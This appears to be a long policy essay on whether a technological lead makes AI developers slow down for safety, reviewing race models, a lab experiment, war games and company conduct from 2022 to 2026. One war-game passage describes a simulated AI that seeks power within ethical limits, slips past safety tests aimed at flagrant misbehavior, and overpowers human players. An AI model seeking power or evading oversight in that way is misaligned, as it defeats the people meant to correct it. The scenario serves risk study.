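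Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. If that distance is zero, the leader moves along with the threshold. Once the firms are level at the threshold, both advance at the speed of safety research. If they are level but far above the threshold, they race, because waiting for safety would take too long.

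Whether pacing is stable depends on how the hazard compares with the profit from going faster. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profit rises by 2 for each unit of its own capability and falls by 1 for each unit of its rival's. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1, but if both keep pace with safety research, which moves at half of full speed, it grows at 0.5. The extra 0.5 from racing is worth the danger if the hazard is below 0.5.

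If a rival will race regardless of what a firm does, the firm gives up half a unit of capability per unit of time by slowing to the speed of safety research, which lowers its profit growth by 1. It still slows down if the hazard is above 1.

| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

The effective hazard is the constant rate that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual hazard, which may rise over time. Fudenberg and Koh set it at 0.9, in the middle region. If the firms start level on the threshold, each values its future profits at 0.40 times its current rate of profit under pacing and 0.345 times under racing. Both would prefer to pace, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing only loses ground, so both can remain in the race.

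### How a longer lead can cause racing

In the middle region, a leader that paces also goes through a period of stagnation before it benefits, and a longer lead makes that period longer. Suppose the leader is exactly on the safety threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant 0.9. If the leader races, its profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard takes away 0.9, for a net rate of 0.1. If it paces, its profits stop growing until the rival catches up, because its own progress adds 1 and the rival's faster progress takes away 1. After that, the profits of both can grow safely at 0.5.

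| Lead | Time until the rival catches up | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.370 | 0.345 | Pace |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.344 | 0.345 | Race |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.337 | 0.345 | Race |

With these numbers, a leader paces if it is less than about 0.29 ahead and races forever if it is further ahead. A longer lead therefore makes the leader less careful, the opposite of the result in Armstrong and colleagues. The two models use different units, so the leads in the two tables are not comparable.

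The cutoff depends on how much the firm cares about the future. The example uses a steep discount rate of 3, but at a rate of 1.5 the leader would pace with a lead of up to about 0.65. The size of the lead affects whether the leader paces only in the middle region, where the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is above 1, a leader on the threshold paces however far ahead it is, and if the hazard is below 0.5, lasting pacing is impossible with any lead.

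Pacing in this model means letting the rival catch up, which is more than Amodei proposes and probably more than Washington would accept. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If the results do apply, chip controls could make a leader race when it would otherwise have paced. The controls would not have this effect if both governments thought the danger was extreme.

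Faster safety research favors pacing, because a leader gives up less by keeping to the threshold when the threshold moves quickly. If safety research moved at 0.8 of full speed instead of half, the two cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would be in the region where only pacing is stable. Fudenberg and Koh also find that patience and a higher hazard favor pacing.

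### Hidden progress

A pacing arrangement is harder to keep when firms hide their best models. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks the arrangement can race unseen during that delay. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that the rival cannot close, since neither can exceed full speed.

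With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing lasts only if the delay is at most about 0.6 units of time, in which a firm that cheated would gain a lead of about 0.3. If the hazard is above 1, pacing lasts whatever the delay, and if it is below 0.5, pacing fails however open the firms are. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal progress, which is also the first step in Amodei's plan.

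Openness makes the race less safe in some other models. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that the effect of information on safety depends partly on how much luck is involved. The better performer always wins in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but here it only has a better chance of winning, and the strength of this effect is called decisiveness. A state whose performance is better by 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 5, and 99 percent of the time at 50.

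More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting precautions. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the reduction in competition has the larger effect unless the race is highly decisive, so in most races it is safer for both sides to know the gap than for each to know only its own capability.

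The Manhattan Project went ahead partly because the US government did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Today's estimates that Chinese models trail by seven or eight months could give American developers the reassurance Einstein lacked, as long as they believe the estimates and consider eight months a wide gap.

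### The laggard's choice

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the leader is 0.1 ahead, the follower's safety level is only 0.1, but this doesn't matter in their model. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption and find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions affect the overall risk. A careful leader cannot make the world safe if the follower's system is dangerous.

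Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examine when the state that is behind takes such risks. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and a state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can use it without risk. Before then, a state can wait or use what it has. The strongest version it can build is the most likely to win and also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

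A laggard at the lowest level has only a crude version of the technology and barely understands it. If it caught up with the leader, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. When enmity is high and the crude version has a reasonable chance of winning, the laggard risks using it, which makes a race with a gap more dangerous than a tie. When enmity is moderate or the crude version rarely works, the laggard waits, and the gap is safer than a tie. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners in a race, where one who is far behind gives up but one who is only somewhat behind may still win by cutting a corner.

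The leader may then become less careful too, because if it expects the laggard to gamble, it has a reason to use its own technology early and end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The risk is often lowest when the laggard is too far behind to win even by gambling, and it rises as the laggard starts to catch up. Stafford and colleagues caution against treating this as a reason to widen or narrow gaps between great powers, since reducing enmity may work better and never raises the risk in their model.

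They also find, like Fudenberg and Koh, that states are more cautious when the danger is greater. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states always use their strongest version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, only the laggard waits, and above 20 percent, both wait. Safety research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop waiting.

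### A small lead can be worse than none

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar pattern with a simpler model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states seek superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field, and each either pauses or races. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's performance, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Luck also affects who wins.

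The formulas in the paper's appendix give the results below for two bitter enemies, for whom losing is worth nothing. The calculation assumes that a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good and that technological uncertainty is low.

| Lead | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Both pause, or both race |
| 0.1 | Both race |
| 0.2 | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

When the states are level, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. At a lead of 0.1, the laggard is so unlikely to win if both pause that it prefers to race. Racing adds 0.15, enough to overtake a leader that pauses, so the leader races too. At a lead of 0.2, the leader can pause and still expect to win, although the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent. The total risk of catastrophe is then about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced.

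Roussel and colleagues call this last outcome subversion. It supports Amodei's argument about the leader, since a long enough lead does make the leader pause. But all the remaining danger then comes from the laggard. The laggard would pause too if it thought a catastrophe was about four times as bad as winning was good, so its view of the danger matters as well as the leader's.

The 15 percent is a round figure that the paper takes from surveys of AI researchers. The model also lets each state choose only once, between two extremes. A state that could slow down by a third, or reverse its choice after a year, might behave differently.

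### Leaders who ease off in patent races

Economists have modeled firms competing for a patent since around 1980, including in a 1983 study that Fudenberg co-authored. Stafford and colleagues cite several results of this kind in which a large gap discourages the laggard. Once the laggard gives up, the leader can slow to the pace it would have chosen without a rival.

This is the closest the older economics comes to the claim that a comfortable lead allows a slowdown. But the leader in this model slows down to save money, because research is expensive and the patent is worth the same whenever the leader gets it, apart from the cost of waiting. The model doesn't include the possibility of a disaster, so any extra time for safety would be a by-product.

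Fudenberg and Koh leave this motive out, since development in their model has no direct cost. Real AI development costs billions of dollars, so a leader without serious rivals might well cut its research budget. But Amodei has observed that developers spend their savings on smarter models, which suggests that the leader wouldn't cut it.

The leader's comfort would also depend on the laggard staying out of the race. Stafford and colleagues do not model the point at which a laggard gives up, but they expect effort and corner-cutting to peak near it, because a little more of either makes the most difference there. If they are right, a policy of widening the gap could be most dangerous shortly before the laggard gives up.

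### More than two developers

The United States has several leading AI developers, and most models predict that developers rush more when there are more competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks.

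Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. If chips withheld from China go to American firms instead, export controls would give each of those firms more resources. In this model, they would all reach AGI sooner, whether the danger rose or fell.

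*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three labs that start out even. Each lab gets the full commercial benefit of hurrying but bears only part of the added danger, because a catastrophe would hurt all three. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing the best human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

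The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the model, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the reward for speed so that the labs race at the assumed pace. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule would lower it to about 4 percent. The gap between racing and the common rule is then much smaller, but racing is still faster and more dangerous.

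Gan also estimates that being a year ahead multiplies a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize against a given rival by 2.5. By the same formula, a two-month lead improves those odds by about 16 percent, and a nine-month lead nearly doubles them. A company that gave up two months would therefore lose a modest advantage, but it would not get much safety in return. If one of the three labs slows to the common-rule pace by itself, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves.

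The risk also rises with the number of labs. Gan calculates a 53 percent chance of catastrophe with two racing labs and an 81 percent chance with four. For the same reason, Gan finds that the White House accord of September 2026, which leaves each company free to choose its speed, would not slow the race.

In Gan's model, if every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about capabilities, the labs slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without the rule. No lab can get ahead, so none gains by hurrying. This is the reverse of the chip argument, since the labs become careful when leads are impossible. The case is idealized, because real companies publish late and keep some findings private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read whatever the companies published.

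Stafford and colleagues come closest to the real situation when they add a third state to their model. When enmity is intermediate and a crude version of the technology is moderately effective, two tied leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a single leader. Two American companies a couple of months apart, with a Chinese company further back, roughly fit this case. But all three players in the model are independent rivals, and no government can bind two of them to the same rule.

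### Facts that decide between the models

Armstrong and colleagues differ from Fudenberg and Koh mainly on whether a leader keeps gaining by getting further ahead. For AI companies, the growing profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model are the more realistic assumption, because companies sell each generation of models while they build the next, and customers pay more for better ones. The fixed prize in Armstrong and colleagues' model would suit a government that believed a single decisive system would settle the contest with China, since the size of its winning margin would hardly matter. If the government thought every further month of lead brought more military power, growing gains would be the better assumption for it too.

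The leader's estimate of the danger matters almost as much. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm races however large its lead if it thinks the hazard is small, and slows down even without a lead if it thinks the hazard is very large. The firms weigh only the danger they see to their own interests, and they would slow down more readily if they also considered the harm a disaster would do to others. All these models also assume that players calculate correctly and expect their rivals to do the same, an assumption that experiments with people can test.

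Stafford and colleagues predict the most trouble from a hostile rival whose second-best technology is still good enough to win with. China seems closer to that kind of rival than to a hopeless one, because its model Kimi K3 got about halfway through the simulated attack in the British and American tests, although completing a simulated attack is very different from winning a contest between great powers. If Chinese leaders thought that their weaker models gave them no real chance, or that the danger to China itself was severe, a long American lead would be much safer.

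The models of a race between two states apply to the chip argument only if the US government, or an agreement among the companies, can set one pace for all American developers. Otherwise each company's nearest rival is another American company, and Gan's model of several labs applies instead.

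## How people use a lead in experiments and war games

Real people often miscalculate, unlike the players in a mathematical model, so researchers also study how people handle a lead by paying volunteers to compete in a simplified race or having experts play companies and governments in a war game. A 2026 experiment found weak signs that a lead makes people more careful, and only if they had not just taken a risk. In war games, players running companies have mostly raced each other, while players advising the US government have split according to how dangerous they thought AI was.

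### A race between pairs of strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paid participants recruited through the website Prolific each played a company racing one other company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had moved further when the game ended won 100 units of game money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a little each round, always 1.4 units more for Unsafe than for Safe.

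A winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 5, 30 or 45 percent chance of losing everything. An outright loser faced no setback.

Of 471 recruits, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people and the 2,888 choices they made from the second round on. They played Unsafe 58 percent of the time.

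Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's taste for gambling, measured by a choice among six lotteries, to predict Unsafe play. Instead, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their lottery choices did not predict Unsafe play. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, people played Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

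After these hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at whether players behaved differently when they were ahead or behind. This analysis was exploratory, so its results are more likely to be flukes than a successful preregistered prediction would be.

### The effect of being ahead

The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each circumstance raises or lowers the chance of an Unsafe choice. In its fullest version, the coefficient for being ahead is −0.296 per step when both players have just played Safe. This means a one-step lead would lower a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to 43 percent.

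This result is barely statistically significant. If a lead had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong 4.8 percent of the time, and the conventional cutoff is 5 percent. In a regression that leaves out each player's first-round choice, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and that probability rises to 11 percent.

The regression also includes interaction terms, which let the effect of a lead depend on what happened in the previous round. For a player who has just played Unsafe, the interaction term raises the coefficient on a lead to −0.296 + 0.466 = +0.170, so a lead no longer makes the player more careful and may make them less careful. Adding the terms for the rival's last choice gives four cases.

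| Previous round | Coefficient per step of lead | Chance of Unsafe with a one-step lead, if 50% without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

The evidence that a player's own last choice matters is fairly strong, since chance would produce an interaction this large only about 1 percent of the time. The estimated effects of the rival's choice are much less certain. It is also unclear whether a lead made the risk-takers more reckless, because the two positive figures are small and each is the sum of several uncertain estimates.

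Without the interaction terms, the regression gives the average effect of a lead across all four cases. That coefficient is +0.106, or +0.065 if the regression includes the first-round choice, and neither is significant at the 5 percent level. On average, players who were ahead were no more careful than players who were behind, and perhaps slightly less. Fernández Domingos and Han's summary, that being ahead reduces Unsafe play, is accurate only for players who had just played Safe.

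The rival's behavior had a larger and more reliable effect. In the version without interactions, a player who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option plays Unsafe 70 percent of the time after seeing the rival do so. Fernández Domingos and Han reproduced the rough differences among the three risk groups with a model containing only four strategies, none of which depends on who is ahead: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

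### Leads that players won by taking risks

Fernández Domingos and Han also report that winners tended to play Unsafe more often than losers. The rules guarantee this, because both players move at least one step per round and each Unsafe choice adds half a step. A player can therefore get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than the rival, and a one-step lead means exactly two more Unsafe choices.

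Every lead in the experiment was therefore won by racing, which makes the interaction harder to interpret. People who like to race get ahead and then keep racing, so the lead itself may have had little effect on their later choices. People who played Unsafe in the first round also tended to play it later, which gives this explanation some support. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their estimates as causal.

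American AI companies' leads over each other resemble the leads in the experiment, insofar as a company gets ahead by moving faster than its competitors. If the pattern carries over, a company that has just rushed into first place is unlikely to slow down, and the best sign that a leader will be careful is that it was careful in the previous round. Chip controls produce a different kind of lead, because they hold the rival back. No player in the experiment got a lead that way, but researchers could test it by giving a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start.

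The experiment's rules should have encouraged a leader to take fewer risks. The prize is fixed, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader spends its whole lead on safety. Suppose a player in a ten-round game is certain to win and expects to earn about 115 units in total. If the maximum risk is 60 percent, each additional Unsafe choice earns only 1.4 units but adds 6 percentage points to the chance of losing the 115, an expected loss of about 7 units. If the maximum is 10 percent, the expected loss is just over 1 unit, so the Unsafe choice is barely worth making.

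Few players could be that certain, since a leader who plays Safe against a rival who plays Unsafe loses a one-step lead in two rounds. Still, the evidence that leaders became more careful is weak, even though two of the game's three versions rewarded a secure leader for being careful. AI companies have less reason to slow down, because they profit from getting further ahead.

The setback also differs from an AI catastrophe. It cost the winner a little over £2 and harmed nobody else. A company that causes a catastrophe bears only part of the damage, so real leaders may take more risks than the players did. But people may be more careful with lives than with £2. The players were 28 years old on average, and 44 percent of them were South African. They had no shareholders or regulators to answer to, and the typical race lasted about ten rounds.

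### Companies and governments in Intelligence Rising

War games include more of the real situation than experiments do. Players act as particular companies and governments, negotiate with each other, and can do things the organizers did not think of. But no two games are alike, and few groups have played enough of them to compare.

Intelligence Rising, one of the oldest games about an AI race, began in 2018 as a free-form role-play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes lessons from its first 30 events. The designers then turned it into a tabletop exercise with firmer rules, usually for four teams. Teams play either governments, such as the United States and China, or developers, such as Microsoft and Baidu. The game's three lead facilitators later reviewed the games played over nearly four years from September 2020.

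According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the facilitators found that a race generally develops between the companies, which emphasize safety to governments but "often" give it low priority internally. The race is weak evidence because the game already simulates race-like conditions. The companies' double-dealing is more informative because players chose it themselves. A government in the game that relied on what companies told it would have believed they were using their time for safety when many were not.

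The facilitators also found that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system. Stafford and colleagues' model similarly predicts that a laggard will gamble because it would lose by waiting. A country that used a long lead to work slowly and carefully would have to consider what its rival might do in the meantime. Axios reports that the game's developers have become more worried about this over time.

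These impressions come from the people who designed and ran the game, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks. Words like "generally" and "often" don't show how many companies put safety first, or whether those companies were ahead or behind.

### RAND's simulated White House

RAND, an American research organization, runs two-hour exercises in which players advise the president during an AI crisis. Girven, writing for the team behind them, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders played for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per run.

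One of the nine scenarios deals directly with an American lead. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. Players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed what it considers to be the AGI threshold, and asks the government for support. If the company is right, the United States is ahead by up to a year.

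Many players wanted to go faster. They often recommended investing capital in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

Other players emphasized the safety risks and recommended steps that could shrink the United States' lead over China in return for an understanding with China that would serve humanity's long-term security. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's.

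In the mathematical models, whether a country races or holds back also depends on how dangerous it believes the technology is and how much it believes it would gain by being first. In the exercises, people with the same lead and the same briefing reached opposite recommendations because they disagreed about those two things. Chip controls would not have settled the disagreement. A longer lead might have made the cautious players' case easier to argue, but everyone in the scenario faced a rival that was developing AI as fast as it could, so we can't tell what the same people would recommend if China were three years behind.

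Girven says the series is meant for preparedness, not prediction. The players advised on a crisis that would end in two hours, and none had to defend a slowdown to Congress or the company's investors.

### The AI 2027 exercises

The AI Futures Project runs a longer game, which can take six hours or more. It was developed alongside *AI 2027*, the group's written scenario, which has one ending in which developers slow down and another in which they race. The scenario draws partly on war games, so its endings are not independent evidence of what players do.

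The game also has a player for the AI, a role Adler describes playing in *A Crisis Simulation Changed How I Think About AI Risk*. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training its successors. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's goals, so the other players had to decide how much time to spend on safety without knowing whether their AI was dangerous, as real developers must.

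Two sessions of the game show how much depends on who holds the lead. In one, the organizers made the American government far more worried about AI, and more competent, than they expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. China had little reason to refuse, because without a deal the United States would probably have won the race. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the United States by supporting it. In the other session, China's government was the worried and competent one, while the American government and companies behaved roughly as the players expected them to. The AIs won easily, as China had less compute and less international influence, and nothing to offer an American side that did not want a deal.

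The United States had the stronger position in both sessions, but used it for safety only when the organizers had given it a government that wanted to do so. The first session supports the bargaining argument for chip controls, since the American advantage helped bring China into the pause. Neither session supports the idea that an advantage makes its holder cautious, because the American government's caution came from the organizers' instructions.

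The American companies in the second session tested their AI for safety, but they looked mainly for flagrant misbehavior and missed an AI that sought power within certain ethical limits. More months of the same tests would not have helped them. The session began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to change anyone's mind. Starting at a different date might have changed who won.

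The game master's rulings also affect the outcome. Players make moves that no rulebook covers, and the game master has to decide quickly whether a treaty holds or a safety technique works. If the game master believes pauses are effective, a team that pauses will tend to do well, and players who know this will be more inclined to pause.

### A war game that could test the chip argument

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes teaching and exploratory games from analytic ones, which organizers design like scientific experiments. They control the variables, test a specific hypothesis, and repeat the game often enough to get statistically meaningful results. Intelligence Rising, the RAND exercises and the AI 2027 game are closer to the exploratory kind. Such games are good at revealing behavior that nobody had put into a model, such as companies misleading governments about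 their priorities, but they cannot measure how often that behavior occurs or how it changes with the size of a lead.

To test the chip argument, organizers could give some American teams a three-month lead over China and others an 18-month lead. They would also have to vary the gap between the American companies, using two sizes, and keep everything else the same. They would then measure how many months of progress each team gave up for safety. With 20 runs for each of the four combinations, the test would take 80 runs, more than RAND completed in a year across all nine of its scenarios.

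War on the Rocks proposes using AI systems as players, which would make it much cheaper to run a game many times, but says researchers would first have to calibrate them. For this question, that would mean checking that an AI playing a chief executive or a president gives up a lead about as readily as a person in the same role.

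## When leading AI companies held back and when they hurried, 2022–2026

Since 2022, AI companies have had real leads over each other and over China, and much of how they used them is on the public record. They hurried mostly because of American competitors. Until the summer of 2026, they showed caution almost entirely by delaying the release of finished models while continuing research on the next ones. That summer, after AI agents broke into real computer systems, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training.

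### Claude and ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic was a startup of about 50 people that had just finished training its first chatbot, Claude. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for TIME, describes a staff in awe of the new model and a chief executive worried about what would happen if he released it. Anthropic kept Claude for internal safety testing and launched it in March 2023. By then OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, was the best-known AI company in the world.

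Amodei gave his reasons in February 2026 on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast. NDTV reports that he had feared an early release would push other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks. He called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

Anthropic gave up the chance to be first on the market, but it may not have had the best model. In August 2022 OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which was stronger than the first Claude, and also kept it private. Anthropic continued its research while it held Claude back, so it delayed a product rather than the technology. A company of 50 people might also have struggled to serve millions of users, the number ChatGPT attracted, though Amodei doesn't give this as a reason for the delay.

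Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot did not prevent a race, and news of the model may have helped start one. Hao and Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that a rumor about the chatbot had spread inside OpenAI before ChatGPT's release. Roose reported in the New York Times that OpenAI's executives told staff in mid-November 2022 to get a chatbot ready within about two weeks, partly because they feared a rival would release one first. If these accounts are right, Anthropic gave up an earlier release for little gain in safety, because OpenAI reacted to the model it believed Anthropic had.

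### Google, Microsoft and GPT-4

Google had an even longer head start. It announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that its executives had turned down engineers who wanted to give the public access to the technology. The executives said it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. An unreliable chatbot could also have damaged the reputation of Google's very profitable search engine, so the company lost little by waiting as long as nobody else had a chatbot.

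Google's caution ended within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and the next month the paper described the company's plans for a "green lane" to approve AI products faster. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. Alba and Love reported in Bloomberg that employees who tried Bard had pleaded with the company not to launch it, and that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled a risk evaluation that found it wasn't ready. Google disputed that she had made the decision alone.

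Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine the day after Google's announcement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance". Within ten days the chatbot had urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife, and Microsoft had limited conversations to five exchanges.

Google's behavior fits half of the chip argument well. Google held back while it had a comfortable lead and hurried when that lead seemed to vanish. But the rival that made it hurry was in San Francisco, so export controls could not have protected Google's lead.

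GPT-4 is the most cited case of a long safety delay. OpenAI launched it on March 14, 2023, about seven months after training ended. The company said it had spent six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and improving the model. More than 50 outside experts also tried to make the model misbehave. Few companies have since tested a major model for that long.

OpenAI was probably ahead of everyone at the time, which again fits the argument. But it also had commercial reasons to wait, since much of the work that makes a model safer, such as training it to follow instructions, also makes it a better product. Nor did OpenAI hold back completely during the wait. It released ChatGPT, built on an older model, and Microsoft later confirmed that Bing's chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4 since February, so members of the public were using GPT-4 five weeks before its official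 launch.

OpenAI had also considered waiting longer, and asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up the race among AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch more quietly would reduce that effect. OpenAI launched without the extra delay and published the forecast along with the model.

### Before and after DeepSeek's R1

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, a model of the same kind that OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. The American lead looked much smaller, and a week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. R1's release therefore provides a rough natural experiment. If a lead over China allows companies to be careful, we would expect them to have been more careful before January 2025 than after.

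Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 on the social network X on January 27 and added that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". No other American executive has said so plainly that a Chinese rival made his company go faster. The remark supports Anthropic's claim that a neck-and-neck race puts pressure on developers.

It is harder to tell which releases OpenAI brought forward. It released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31, but Altman had announced on January 17, three days before R1, that it would ship in a couple of weeks. A better candidate is deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI released it to its highest-paying subscribers on February 2 and published its system card, which describes the model's risks and how the company tested for them, on February 25. Altman didn't say which releases he meant, and OpenAI may have planned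 the February 2 release date all along.

Stronger evidence of haste came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities, after previously giving them months. Some testers of o3, the full-size successor to o1, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That may well be true, but automated tests are designed to detect dangers their designers already have in mind.

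OpenAI's safety testing had already shrunk from months to about a week before R1 came out, so R1 does not explain the short tests. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, eight months before R1, and the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the main safety tests into a single week. The competitor OpenAI was concerned about then was Google. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, and they did so with one day to spare.

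In 2025, several companies released models without publishing safety documentation at the same time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, and it immediately topped a popular chatbot ranking. Google took about three weeks to publish the model's safety documentation, despite having pledged to report on safety tests. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying that it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety documentation in August. Google's case is the most telling because the model had just put the company in the lead.

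R1 also changed perceptions of the gap more than the gap itself. Amodei judged in a January 2025 essay that DeepSeek's previous model was about as good as American models seven to ten months older, close to the average lag that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Perceptions matter more for this test because companies act on the lead they think they have. Most likely, R1 sped OpenAI up somewhat, but OpenAI had used none of its earlier, more comfortable lead over China for longer testing.

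### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, the first time since 2023 that a leading company had openly withheld its best model from the public for safety reasons. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), it limited access to a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies under a program called Project Glasswing so that defenders could repair their software first.

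This time Anthropic did seem to be ahead, and well ahead of China. Its *2028* paper quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

Anthropic held the model back for about two months, until it had built protections against the danger it had named. In late May it announced "swift progress" on safeguards, and on June 9 it released Fable 5, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, describes as the first widespread release of a model from the more powerful Mythos class. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75* explains that Fable 5 had capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's, and that Anthropic also made a version without the strict safeguards, Mythos 5. A federal order restricted Fable 5 within days of its release.

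But the delay affected customers rather than research. Only people outside Anthropic were denied the model, and the company continued to develop models and released another, Opus 4.8, during the wait. The precaution may even have lengthened the lead over China by preventing others from distilling the model. The company did not suffer for long either. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune in August that it was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue.

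In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus suspects that the restriction was publicity. He argues that Anthropic tacked some guardrails onto a model it had called too dangerous and then released it. He points to 2019, when OpenAI said its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. OpenAI released the full model almost nine months later. Several of the people involved, including Amodei, later founded Anthropic.

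The comparison is a fair warning about self-interested announcements, but the evidence of danger was much better in 2026. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. An attacker with access to the same model would be able to find such bugs too.

### The pauses of summer 2026

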